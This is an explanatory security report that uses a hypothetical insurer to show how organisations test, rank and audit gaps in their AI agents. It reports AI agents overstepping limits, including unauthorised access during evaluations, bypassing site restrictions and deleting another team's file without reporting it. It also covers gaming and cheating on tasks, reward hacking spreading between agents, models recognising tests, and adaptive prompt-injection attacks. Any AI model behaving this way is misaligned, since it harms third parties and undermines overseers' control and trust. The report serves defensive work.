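The last column gives the highest rate consistent with the evidence, and the true rate may be far lower, or even zero. But the insurer would need about 5,800 failed attempts to bring that worst case down to 5%.

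#### Attackers who learn

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they rarely are. If the 300 emails are variations on ten ideas, the insurer effectively has closer to ten independent attempts, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 26%.

Real attackers pose a more serious problem because they change their approach after each failure, so their next attempt may be much better than the previous 300. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the study of 12 published defences that Willison summarised, measured the effect of this adaptation. A standard fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences meant to stop prompt injection. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the success rate was above 95% for both. In an online contest, more than 500 participants found 265 successful attacks on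 one of the two defences and 178 on the other.

So a test with a fixed list can understate the danger almost a hundredfold. However, the researchers gave themselves plenty of computing power, and they were attacking defences meant to make a model resist malicious text. Their figures apply to the insurer's 300 emails, but not to a database that rejects a credential, because better wording has no effect on that rejection.

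A report of a null result is therefore more useful if it describes the attackers' effort instead of counting their attempts. "Four experienced people who knew the design spent three weeks trying to change a bank account and failed" gives the insurer a fair idea of which attackers it can keep out. If the testers were allowed to see how the assistant responded and adjust their emails, the report should include that too.

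### AI models as the red team

A review's result also depends on how capable the attacker is, and AI models have quickly become better at attacking networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models had solved the much harder Zero Energy by December.

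| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the run counts and reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate above about 78% on this network.

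Zero Energy has separate sections for corporate systems, management and research. Its defences include a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that watches each machine for attacks. The models started on a machine with network access but no account in the company's domains. They were given no hints and had to obtain the protected form of the research section's main administrator password. Zorz reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

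#### The test conditions

Several conditions made the task easier than an attack on a well-run company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alerts. A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security patches from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings also let a model make its connections appear to come from inside the network, so it could reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Zero trust guards against such mistakes by not trusting a connection based on its location.

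Other conditions make the comparison uncertain in both directions. The network was small and entirely on-premises, while most companies use cloud services. It had no real users for an attacker to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that companies accumulate. AISI also thinks a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' results.

The lack of defenders probably matters most. A median of 15.4 hours gives an alert team time to act, but companies may not have that long, because GPT-6.2 Astra took about a third of the time GPT-6 Astra did.

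#### Cheaper reviews and cheaper attacks

At $168 a run, the insurer could attack a copy of its network every week for less than $9,000 a year in model fees. A year earlier, that would have been very cheap for any kind of red team. These fees don't cover the people who build the copy, supervise the run, check the findings and make the repairs. For many organisations, repairs will become the bottleneck, since a weekly review can find problems faster than a small team can fix them.

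Attacks become cheaper in the same way. Someone with $16,800 could pay for 100 runs at that median price and go after companies that were never worth a skilled attacker's time. The public versions of the models have safeguards, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that its results don't reflect performance with them on. The safeguards make misuse harder, but the insurer doesn't control them and shouldn't count them among its own defences. The National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

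If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, whose attempts failed, Zero Energy would have looked secure. A clean result can become worthless when a better attacker appears, even if the network hasn't changed. An organisation that uses AI for its reviews should therefore record which model it used and repeat the review when a clearly stronger one appears.

### When a model suspects a test

Red teams often test an agent's behaviour, for example by checking whether the insurer's claims assistant obeys a hidden instruction. The result is less reliable if the agent can tell it is being tested and acts differently, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn. The assistant might recognise test emails if they use invented customers or arrive 300 in a row.

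If the assistant recognises four out of five test emails as tests and behaves more carefully on those, only 60 of the 300 attempts show how it treats real emails. The 95% upper limit on its failure rate for real emails then rises from 1% to about 5%, and the insurer cannot calculate that figure without knowing how many tests the assistant recognised.

A test can also make a model's behaviour look worse than it would be in real use, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may do things that it would refuse to do on a real system.

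Enforcement tests, such as the scripted ones described earlier, don't have this problem, because a database applies the same rule whether or not a request is a test. This is a good reason to have the database limit what the assistant can change, rather than rely on the assistant to behave well. Behavioural tests still have some use, because an agent that fails even when it may suspect a test has a definite problem.

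The same doubt applies when the model is the tester. The agencies mention agents that conceal vulnerabilities instead of reporting them. The insurer can check for this by planting five weaknesses in the copy of its network without telling the model. If the model's report lists none of the five, the insurer shouldn't believe the rest of it. Finding all five is weaker evidence, since planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones.

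### Harm done by testing

Tests can hurt people who have nothing to do with them. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic described cases in which Claude, its AI model, had taken unintended actions on real systems, both during evaluations and while the company's own staff were using it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups:

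- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
- working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House, and judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It also suspended live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

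Anthropic considers these actions much less severe than four earlier incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber security evaluations. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) also shows how hard it can be to discover such harm later. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth, from January 2026. Anthropic found the fourth in August, then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity.

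AISI has had the same trouble with internet access that it enabled on purpose. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one cyber security challenge. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its Mythos 5 model did so in 9 of its 43 runs. AISI no longer enables internet access by default for its cyber tests.

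Some models may need closer containment than others. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carries out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people install, and the insurer's package mirror would allow one. If the insurer used that model to test its defences, the model could alter libraries without authorisation.

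Before any AI-led review, the insurer should repeat its check that the test environment cannot reach the internet, whatever it has told the model. It also needs a way to stop a run automatically. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to break out of a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks any flagged action before execution, ends the task and alerts a person. A classifier can miss things, so the insurer still needs a closed network.

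Working offline makes a review less realistic, because an agent that normally uses real websites is tested only on copies, which won't include every login page or odd form. The insurer can partly make up for this with a short supervised session on live sites whose owners have agreed to it, with a person approving each form before the agent submits it.

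## Deciding what to examine and fix first

The insurer knows of 150 AI components, and its staff can't run every test on all of them. It has to rank both the places nobody has examined and the known gaps that are still open. The two rankings need separate calculations, because an unexamined place may have no gap, and an audit may miss a gap that is there.

### Where to look next

For each place it could examine, the insurer estimates five quantities:

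- **q**, the chance that a gap exists there
- **a**, the chance that somebody or something uses the gap within a year, if it exists
- **L**, the loss if that happens
- **d**, the chance that an audit finds the gap, if it exists
- **c**, the number of days the audit takes

It then calculates:

priority = q × a × L × d / c

The first three terms give the expected yearly loss from the place. Multiplying by *d* leaves the part that an audit would reveal, and dividing by *c* gives that amount per day of work. The figure holds only if somebody repairs what the audit finds, because an audit prevents nothing by itself.

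Before anyone had asked the five questions, the insurer had four places it could examine. One of them, the vendor cache, might leak prompts from the insurer's developers to the vendor's other customers.

| Place | q | a | L | d | c | Priority per audit day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims-tool credential | 0.5 | 0.2 | $2m | 0.8 | 5 | $32,000 |
| Model server | 0.2 | 0.3 | $0.5m | 0.9 | 1 | $27,000 |
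| Package mirror | 0.3 | 0.1 | $5m | 0.6 | 6 | $15,000 |
| Vendor cache | 0.1 | 0.05 | $1m | 0.5 | 10 | $250 |

A manager who ranked these by loss alone would start with the mirror and leave the model server until last. With six days available, that manager would spend all six on the mirror and could expect to uncover $90,000 of yearly loss. A manager who spent the same six days on the credential and the model server could expect to uncover $187,000. The order matters less when more time is available, because in 12 days both managers would get to the credential and the mirror.

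#### After a search that finds nothing

The formula is a version of a rule from search theory, which American mathematicians developed during the Second World War to hunt submarines. The US Navy used search theory in 1968 to find the wreck of its submarine *Scorpion*. A searcher divides the sea into areas, estimates the probability that the target is in each, and looks next where a day's work is most likely to find it. If the search finds nothing, the searcher lowers the probability for that area, and the other areas become better places to look by comparison.

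Suppose the insurer spends five days on the claims-tool credential and finds no gap. Either there was none, which had a chance of 0.5, or there was one and the audit missed it, which had a chance of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The chance that a gap exists is now:

q = 0.1 / (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.17

The priority of a second search falls from $32,000 to about $10,700, which is below the mirror's. The insurer should move on, although one gap in six would remain.

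Even $10,700 is probably too high. It assumes that a second audit would find 80% of the gaps the first one missed, the same rate as the first audit. The same people using the same method would tend to miss the same things, so a second audit of the credential should use a different method, such as a scripted test if the first was a review of settings.

#### How far to trust the order

All these inputs are invented. A real insurer would be partly guessing at its own, so it should check which guesses decide the order. If *q* for the credential is 0.4 instead of 0.5, its priority drops to $25,600 and the model server comes first. The mirror would come first if its yearly chance of use were 0.22 instead of 0.1. The vendor cache's priority would have to be 60 times higher to match the mirror's.

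Suppose the estimates of *q*, *a*, *L* and *c* are each within a factor of two of the truth 95% of the time, and the errors are unrelated. A rough calculation then gives a probability of only about 57% that the credential belongs above the model server, and 78% that it belongs above the mirror. The chance that the cache belongs above the mirror is far below one in a thousand. The order of the first two is therefore not worth a meeting, and there is little reason to worry about leaving the cache until last.

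The insurer can replace some guesses with data. Its past audits show how often similar places had gaps, and timesheets show how long the work took. It can estimate *d* by planting a few harmless gaps and counting how many the auditors find. The yearly chance that someone exploits a gap is the hardest to measure, since most companies have had too few incidents to estimate it from. That chance also rises for every gap an outsider can reach as AI-run attacks get cheaper.

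The formula has two other weaknesses. It treats a 10% chance of losing $5 million the same as a certain loss of $500,000, which is wrong if losing $5 million would bankrupt the company. And if someone mistakenly guesses a very low *q* for a place, nobody will ever look there and discover the mistake. Using perhaps one audit day in ten to examine a place chosen at random protects against this without taking much time.

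### Which known gap to repair first

Once somebody has confirmed a gap, *q* is 1 and *d* no longer matters. What counts is how much of the expected loss a repair removes and how long it takes:

repair priority = a × L × share of the loss removed / repair days

Suppose the insurer has now confirmed gaps in the first three places, and its engineers propose four repairs.

| Repair | a × L | Share removed | Days | Priority per repair day |
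|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block uploads from the test environment to the mirror | $500,000 | 50% | 0.5 | $500,000 |
| Make the model server refuse callers that skip the gateway | $150,000 | 90% | 0.5 | $270,000 |
| Give the claims assistant a credential for one claim at a time | $400,000 | 90% | 4 | $90,000 |
| Rebuild the mirror with a login for every user | $500,000 | 80% | 10 | $40,000 |

The mirror was third in the queue for auditing, and its full repair ranks last here, but a partial repair that takes half a day ranks first. Looking for a quick partial repair for each large gap can therefore matter more than ranking the full repairs precisely.

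The partial repair could become permanent. OpenAI's July repair of its own mirror was also partial, and it held for about a day. The insurer should keep the rebuild on the list, with its *a* × *L* reduced to $250,000 after the block, and set a date for the rebuild.

### Borrowing a ready-made score

Most security teams use published schemes for ranking software vulnerabilities instead of estimating losses for each flaw. These schemes save a lot of work where they apply.

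The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. An assessor records how an attacker reaches the flaw, how hard the attack is, what privileges it needs, whether a user has to do something, and how badly it affects the secrecy, accuracy and availability of data. Published scores usually cover only these factors, so a flaw scores the same on an empty test machine as on the claims database. An organisation can adjust the score for its own circumstances, but someone has to do that for each machine.

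The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (**EPSS**), which Anthropic recommends in its advice on AI-accelerated attacks, uses a statistical model trained on past attacks to forecast the chance that a vulnerability will be exploited in the next 30 days. A constant forecast of 2% would mean a yearly chance of about 22%, or 1 − 0.98^(365/30). This figure is too high to use as *a* for most single companies, because EPSS forecasts exploitation anywhere in the world.

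Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (**SSVC**), which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed with CISA, replaces the score with a decision tree. In CISA's version, the analyst asks whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether an attacker could automate the attack, whether it gives partial or total control, and how much essential work and public well-being depend on the system. The answers lead to one of four decisions, ranging from "Track" (monitor the flaw) to "Act" (fix it as soon as possible). Anyone who disagrees with the decision can see which answer to dispute. However, because there are only four possible decisions, many flaws receive the same one.

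OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (**AIVSS**) combines a flaw's CVSS score with ratings of the agent it affects. A 2025 draft rates ten features, including autonomy, use of tools, memory and unpredictability, at 0, 0.5 or 1 each. It averages their sum with the CVSS score, then adjusts for known attacks. Scoring autonomy is sensible because the same flaw does more harm in a program that acts by itself. Averaging is harder to defend because it can rank a flaw in an agent below the same flaw in ordinary software. For example, a flaw with a CVSS score of 9 gets a 6 before the adjustment if the agent's features add up to 3.

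| Scheme | For a known flaw in the model server's software | For the open package mirror |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | A published score | No published score, though staff could work one out |
| EPSS | A new forecast every day | Nothing |
| SSVC | One of four decisions | One of four decisions |
| AIVSS | A score that depends on the agent using it | Very little, since the mirror is not an agent |

The last column causes difficulty here because the mirror's gap is not a flaw in a product. SSVC adapts best to this kind of audit because its questions make sense without a catalogue entry.

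#### What data exist for AI systems

Public data on how often agents cause harm is much more limited. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. A language model sorted the incidents, but nobody verified them. It rated 3.4% as severe and 17.1% as significant. Destructive actions were involved in 622 incidents, and misuse of credentials in only 49. These counts can suggest which kinds of harm to include in an estimate of *L*, but they can't be used to calculate *a* because nobody knows how many agent sessions ended without a complaint. Users are also less likely to notice, and so to report, a misused key than a deleted folder.

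*Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a smaller, more detailed collection. In 25 cases an agent both overstepped its authority and deceived someone. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. This supports adding missing logs early, since one log helps with many gaps. The argument is weaker than it looks, because an agent that did erase the evidence would be less likely to appear in such a collection.

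### One repair for many paths

None of these scores reflects how gaps combine, as the insurer's five minor findings did in the red-team example. The alternative is to rank connections by how many attack paths go through them. A connection that many paths share is called a choke point.

Suppose the insurer's reachability analysis lists 12 paths an outsider could take to change a bank account. Seven end with someone using the assistant's credential directly on the claims database, and five of those seven begin at the package mirror. In the remaining five of the 12 paths, the assistant follows an instruction hidden in an email.

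| Connection to repair | Paths it blocks at first | Paths it blocks once the direct route is closed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route to the claims database | 7 | – |
| Uploads to the package mirror | 5 | 0 |
| Assistant's power to change bank details without confirmation | 5 | 5 |

The last two repairs look equally useful until the insurer closes the direct route. After that, repairing the mirror blocks no further path to a bank account, while the confirmation step blocks all five that remain. The insurer should therefore recount after each repair instead of working down the original list.

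An even better fix would be to move the confirmation into the claims database, so that no caller can change a bank account without the customer's approval. All 12 paths end there, so this one fix would block them all. It would probably take longer, because every program that edits claims would need changes.

A plain count of paths gives equal weight to one that starts with a stranger's email and one that requires a foothold in the test environment, though the first is much easier to use. A count for one kind of harm also leaves out others. For example, the mirror still lets an attacker put an altered library on a developer's laptop and steal source code. If the insurer relies on a single repair to block 12 paths, all 12 reopen if that repair fails. A second control at a choke point is therefore worth having if it doesn't share a cause of failure with the first, even though it blocks no additional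 path on the map.

### When a coloured grid misleads

Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis, severity on the other, and cells coloured green, yellow or red. It needs no dollar figures and fits on one slide.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that a risk matrix can rank risks worse than chance. If someone picks two hazards at random, a typical matrix gives a clear and correct answer about which is larger only rarely, perhaps less than one time in ten. The worst errors occur when more frequent events tend to be less severe, as is normal in security.

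A two-by-two grid is enough to show how this happens. Suppose a likelihood above 50% a year counts as high, and so does a severity above $5 million.

| Risk | Yearly chance | Loss | Colour | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | $6.5m | Yellow, because the severity is high | $650,000 |
| B | 35% | $4m | Green, because both are low | $1,400,000 |

The manager would deal with A first, although B costs more than twice as much on average. Cox constructed a case in which most yellow risks are smaller than every green one. In that case, a coin toss would identify the larger of a yellow and a green risk more often than the colours would.

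No colouring of a risk matrix can sort risks exactly by expected loss, because risks with the same expected loss lie on a curve, while the cells are rectangles. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that a three-by-three grid has only one possible colouring if it must meet three modest conditions, the main one being that every red risk is larger than every green one. In that colouring, the lowest row and the left column are green, the top right corner is red, and the rest is yellow.

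On a grid like that, with likelihood divided into equal thirds, all four of the insurer's places would be green, because their yearly chances of use, from 5% to 30%, all fall in the lowest row. Yet their expected losses, if the gaps exist, range from $50,000 to $500,000.

#### The replies to Cox

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's criticism of risk matrices on 12 infections that patients can catch from donated blood. The more severe infections were rarer, with a rank correlation of −0.81, but the matrix still put the real infections in a sensible order, with the yellow ones riskier than the green ones. The green category was very coarse, with risks that differed a thousandfold. The researchers produced the error Cox predicted only by adding four invented data points that followed the same trend. They conclude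 that a matrix should inform a decision but not drive it.

That is a fair defence, but the test was easy. Good management of blood supplies had already removed the worst risks, so no real infection fell into the two highest categories. An organisation that has just begun to examine its AI agents may have risks of every size.

*Improving risk matrices* (2012) takes a different approach. It recommends logarithmic axes, on which each step multiplies the likelihood or the loss by a fixed amount, and finds that they ease some of the problems. If each step is a factor of ten and the colours follow the diagonals, only risks on neighbouring diagonals can end up in the wrong order, and by no more than a factor of ten. An error of that size leaves the ranking crude but usable, since the insurer's losses probably range from thousands of dollars to millions.

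*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 participants on whether people read the grids correctly. Matrices did not always work better than plain text, but labels that showed the uneven steps between categories helped. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) agrees with Cox and argues for replacing categories with ranges of numbers and probability distributions.

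Both sides accept that the errors are real, so they disagree less than they seem to. Rough numbers are the better choice for the insurer. The 0.1 for the mirror may be as much of a guess as "unlikely", but a colleague can challenge it, and anyone can calculate whether changing it to 0.2 would alter the decision. A logarithmic grid is still a reasonable way to present the result to a board.

### The same gap with a different model

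The value of *a* depends partly on which AI model could exploit the gap. An agent that looks for shortcuts is more likely to use an open mirror than one that stays within its task, even if the network and credentials are the same.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, has measured how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating here includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that had to free space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and filed no report.

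The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The margins of error are wide, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%. Small differences in the ranking therefore mean little, but chance can't explain a 78-fold difference between the best and worst models.

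Suppose the insurer switches the agents in its test environment from a model that rarely cheats to one that often does. If that raises the mirror's yearly chance of use from 10% to more than about 21%, the mirror moves to the top of the audit list. The insurer should therefore redo the ranking when it changes models, because the order could change even if nobody has touched the mirror.

The insurer also has to use the right measurement for each gap, because a model that lowers one risk may raise another. Faisal reports that Google's newest models cheated more than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models but were among the strongest in Gray Swan's separate test of prompt injection. The cheating rate is relevant to the mirror, where the danger is an agent that takes its own shortcuts. For the claims assistant, the insurer should look at the injection results, because the danger is a stranger's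 email.

#### Whether the rates carry over

The insurer would be wrong to put 62.8%, or even the ratio of 78, straight into the formula, because Gray Swan measures cheating per run in scenarios designed to offer an opportunity to cheat. The insurer needs the chance per year on its own tasks, most of which offer no such opportunity. AISI also treats its own counts of cheating as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases, and NIST similarly warns that its figures are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

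The best evidence on how tests compare with real use comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer from each and had a new model write a replacement. They counted the misbehaviour in these answers and compared it with the misbehaviour seen after the model's release. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

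The forecasts were generally within two to five times the real rate. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction 92% of the time in the categories that an older method also covered. The older method, which uses prompts that had already caused trouble, was right 54% of the time, close to chance. So even the order of two models on a hard test may not hold in ordinary use. However, the models compared were successive releases from one company, and their differences were mostly much smaller than Gray Swan's 78-fold gap. A gap that large probably does persist in some form.

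Even the better method badly underestimated one behaviour. OpenAI's researchers predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers, GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service.

Conventional tests are also easy to recognise. A detector using GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the conventional test runs as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that this may be unavoidable for high-stakes tasks, since a model could reasonably doubt that such a task is real.

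The insurer can copy OpenAI's method on a small scale by replaying 5,000 of last month's emails through a new model, with simulated tools so that no real claim changes. If the assistant never oversteps its task in the replay, it probably does so on fewer than 0.06% of emails. At 100,000 emails a year, that could still mean up to 60 mistakes. Ordinary emails also contain few attacks, so the replay measures the assistant's own errors but barely tests its resistance to hidden instructions.

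#### Agents that learn from one another

A rate measured on single agents can also be far too low for a group. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. Labelling the cheat as rejected offered little protection. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

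These tasks had automatic checks, so the percentages won't transfer to the insurer. The mechanism probably will, which raises the priority of any place where agents can read one another's work. The package mirror is one such place, since OpenAI's agents used theirs as a message board. After the insurer catches an agent using a forbidden shortcut, the repair also isn't finished until the insurer deletes the description of that shortcut from any files other agents read.

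### Deciding without probabilities

Some organisations will have no basis for estimating *a* at all. Clinton describes how Anthropic reviews a proposed agent, using four questions and no probabilities:

1. What untrusted content does it take in?
2. What can it do, and on whose behalf?
3. How bad would the result be if it went wrong, judged as scope times severity?
4. Can the organisation see what it does, and tell its actions from a person's?

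These questions suit a company deciding whether to approve an agent, because a new agent has no history to base estimates on. They are meant to find the conditions under which the company could approve it. They are less useful for choosing between two serious gaps. The insurer could use the answers in the formula, since the first two bear mainly on *a* and the last two on *L*.

Clinton's own example shows a weakness in the first question, whether an agent reads anything untrusted. If it doesn't, Clinton puts the agent-specific risk near zero and advises moving quickly. Anthropic had such an incident-response agent, which read only internal logs and messages. In November 2025 the company moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, before anyone was present, the agent asked another agent to write a fix, which nobody had told it to do. No harm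 followed, because a person reviewed the fix before it went live. The agent still read nothing untrusted, and the protection came from limits on what it could do. Clinton similarly advises setting limits that don't rely on what today's model seems unable to do.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, or whether the organisation could stop doing the task. Following this advice reduces *L* in the formula. If the insurer removed the claims assistant's ability to change bank details, the loss might fall from $2 million to $100,000. The credential's audit priority would then fall from $32,000 a day to $1,600.

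Having clerks change customers' bank accounts by hand can cost much less than the loss it prevents. If 200 customers a month change their accounts and each change takes a clerk six minutes, the work takes 20 hours a month. The expected loss from the credential was $200,000 a year. The saving is also fairly certain, because it doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of how likely an attack is. Where the insurer can cheaply remove the dangerous action from a task, it should do that before calculating expected losses.

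The agencies' rule is hard to follow when an agent needs sensitive access to do its job, as a coding agent needs to see the source code. In such cases, both Clinton and the agencies recommend starting with limited access and expanding it with experience, which also gives the insurer its first real data on *a*. Restricting agents' tasks also wouldn't put the package mirror on anyone's list, because serving files to the whole company isn't an agent's task.

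## How far an audit can be trusted

Suppose the insurer hires an outside firm to examine its AI systems, and the firm reports no serious gaps. That finding is also a security claim, so the insurer should ask for the evidence behind it. Even an honest report can mislead, depending on what the audit covered, what the auditors could see, who controlled them and how old the evidence is.

The firm may have examined only the 150 components on the insurer's list, which probably leaves out at least 30 others. Anthropic's first search for break-ins by Claude was also incomplete, and staff found the missing transcripts only while preparing material for the research organisation METR.

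Auditors' tests and access limit what they can conclude, even within the agreed scope. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but the tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. An auditor who can only send emails to the claims assistant won't discover that the claims database accepts the assistant's credential directly.

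The firm may also have designed the controls it is judging, or hope to sell the insurer next year's audit. If the firm finishes the audit in March and a developer gives the assistant a new tool in April, the report no longer describes the system in use.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models between February and July. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security readers. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment Anthropic doesn't know about is very unlikely to pervade a model's behaviour, and that safeguards would probably limit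 the harm from what remains.

METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples withheld from the public. The reviewers call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's check.

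Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

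The reason for agreeing that the risk is low matters as much as the agreement itself. If safeguards are keeping the risk low, the finding may also hold for the next model, but if the risk is low because today's models can't do enough damage, the finding may not hold for a stronger one.

The doubt about detection is just as important. Suppose the insurer thinks there is an 80% chance that its systems are sound, and the audit would give a sound system a clean report 95% of the time. If it would also give an unsound system a clean report 80% of the time, a clean report raises the insurer's confidence only to 83%:

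0.8 × 0.95 / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.83

If the audit would pass an unsound system only 10% of the time, the same clean report would raise that confidence to 97%.

In May, METR (2026) made a similar criticism of Anthropic's February report. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample, and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original report.

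#### More access, more redaction

METR's next reviews drew on much more internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The accompanying study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers could therefore check less of what METR relied on, even though deeper access had let METR learn more.

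Anthropic says the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it wants to be publicly accountable, but that some relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It has therefore begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and expects outside evaluators to publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic also acknowledges in its risk report that its models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes.

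Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues for publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible, partly because outsiders can then tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one, which is hard to do from a verdict alone. Cotra has worked on METR's investigations but writes in a personal capacity.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has criticised Anthropic's reports, which is some evidence that it can resist pressure. But a company that can end an audit may still influence the auditor without threatening to end it.

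### Four levels of assurance

A clean report is easier to judge if it states what the audit could have detected. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. The levels are designed for companies that build the most advanced models, but the distinctions are useful elsewhere.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditors do | What they may still miss |
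|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Test one system from outside, read some internal documents, interview key staff | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Repeat a sample of the company's tests, study decision records, interview staff across departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample, sophisticated fraud |
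| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Examine any system or decision, with extensive continuous monitoring | Compromised monitoring, collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Check hardware, inspect sites without warning, use several independent teams | Completely new ways to evade the checks |

The largest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3, where auditors start looking for deception. At AAL-1 they take most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2 they rely mainly on direct evidence, but still assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them. Audits at these two levels can therefore find mistakes and negligence but are less likely to find fraud.

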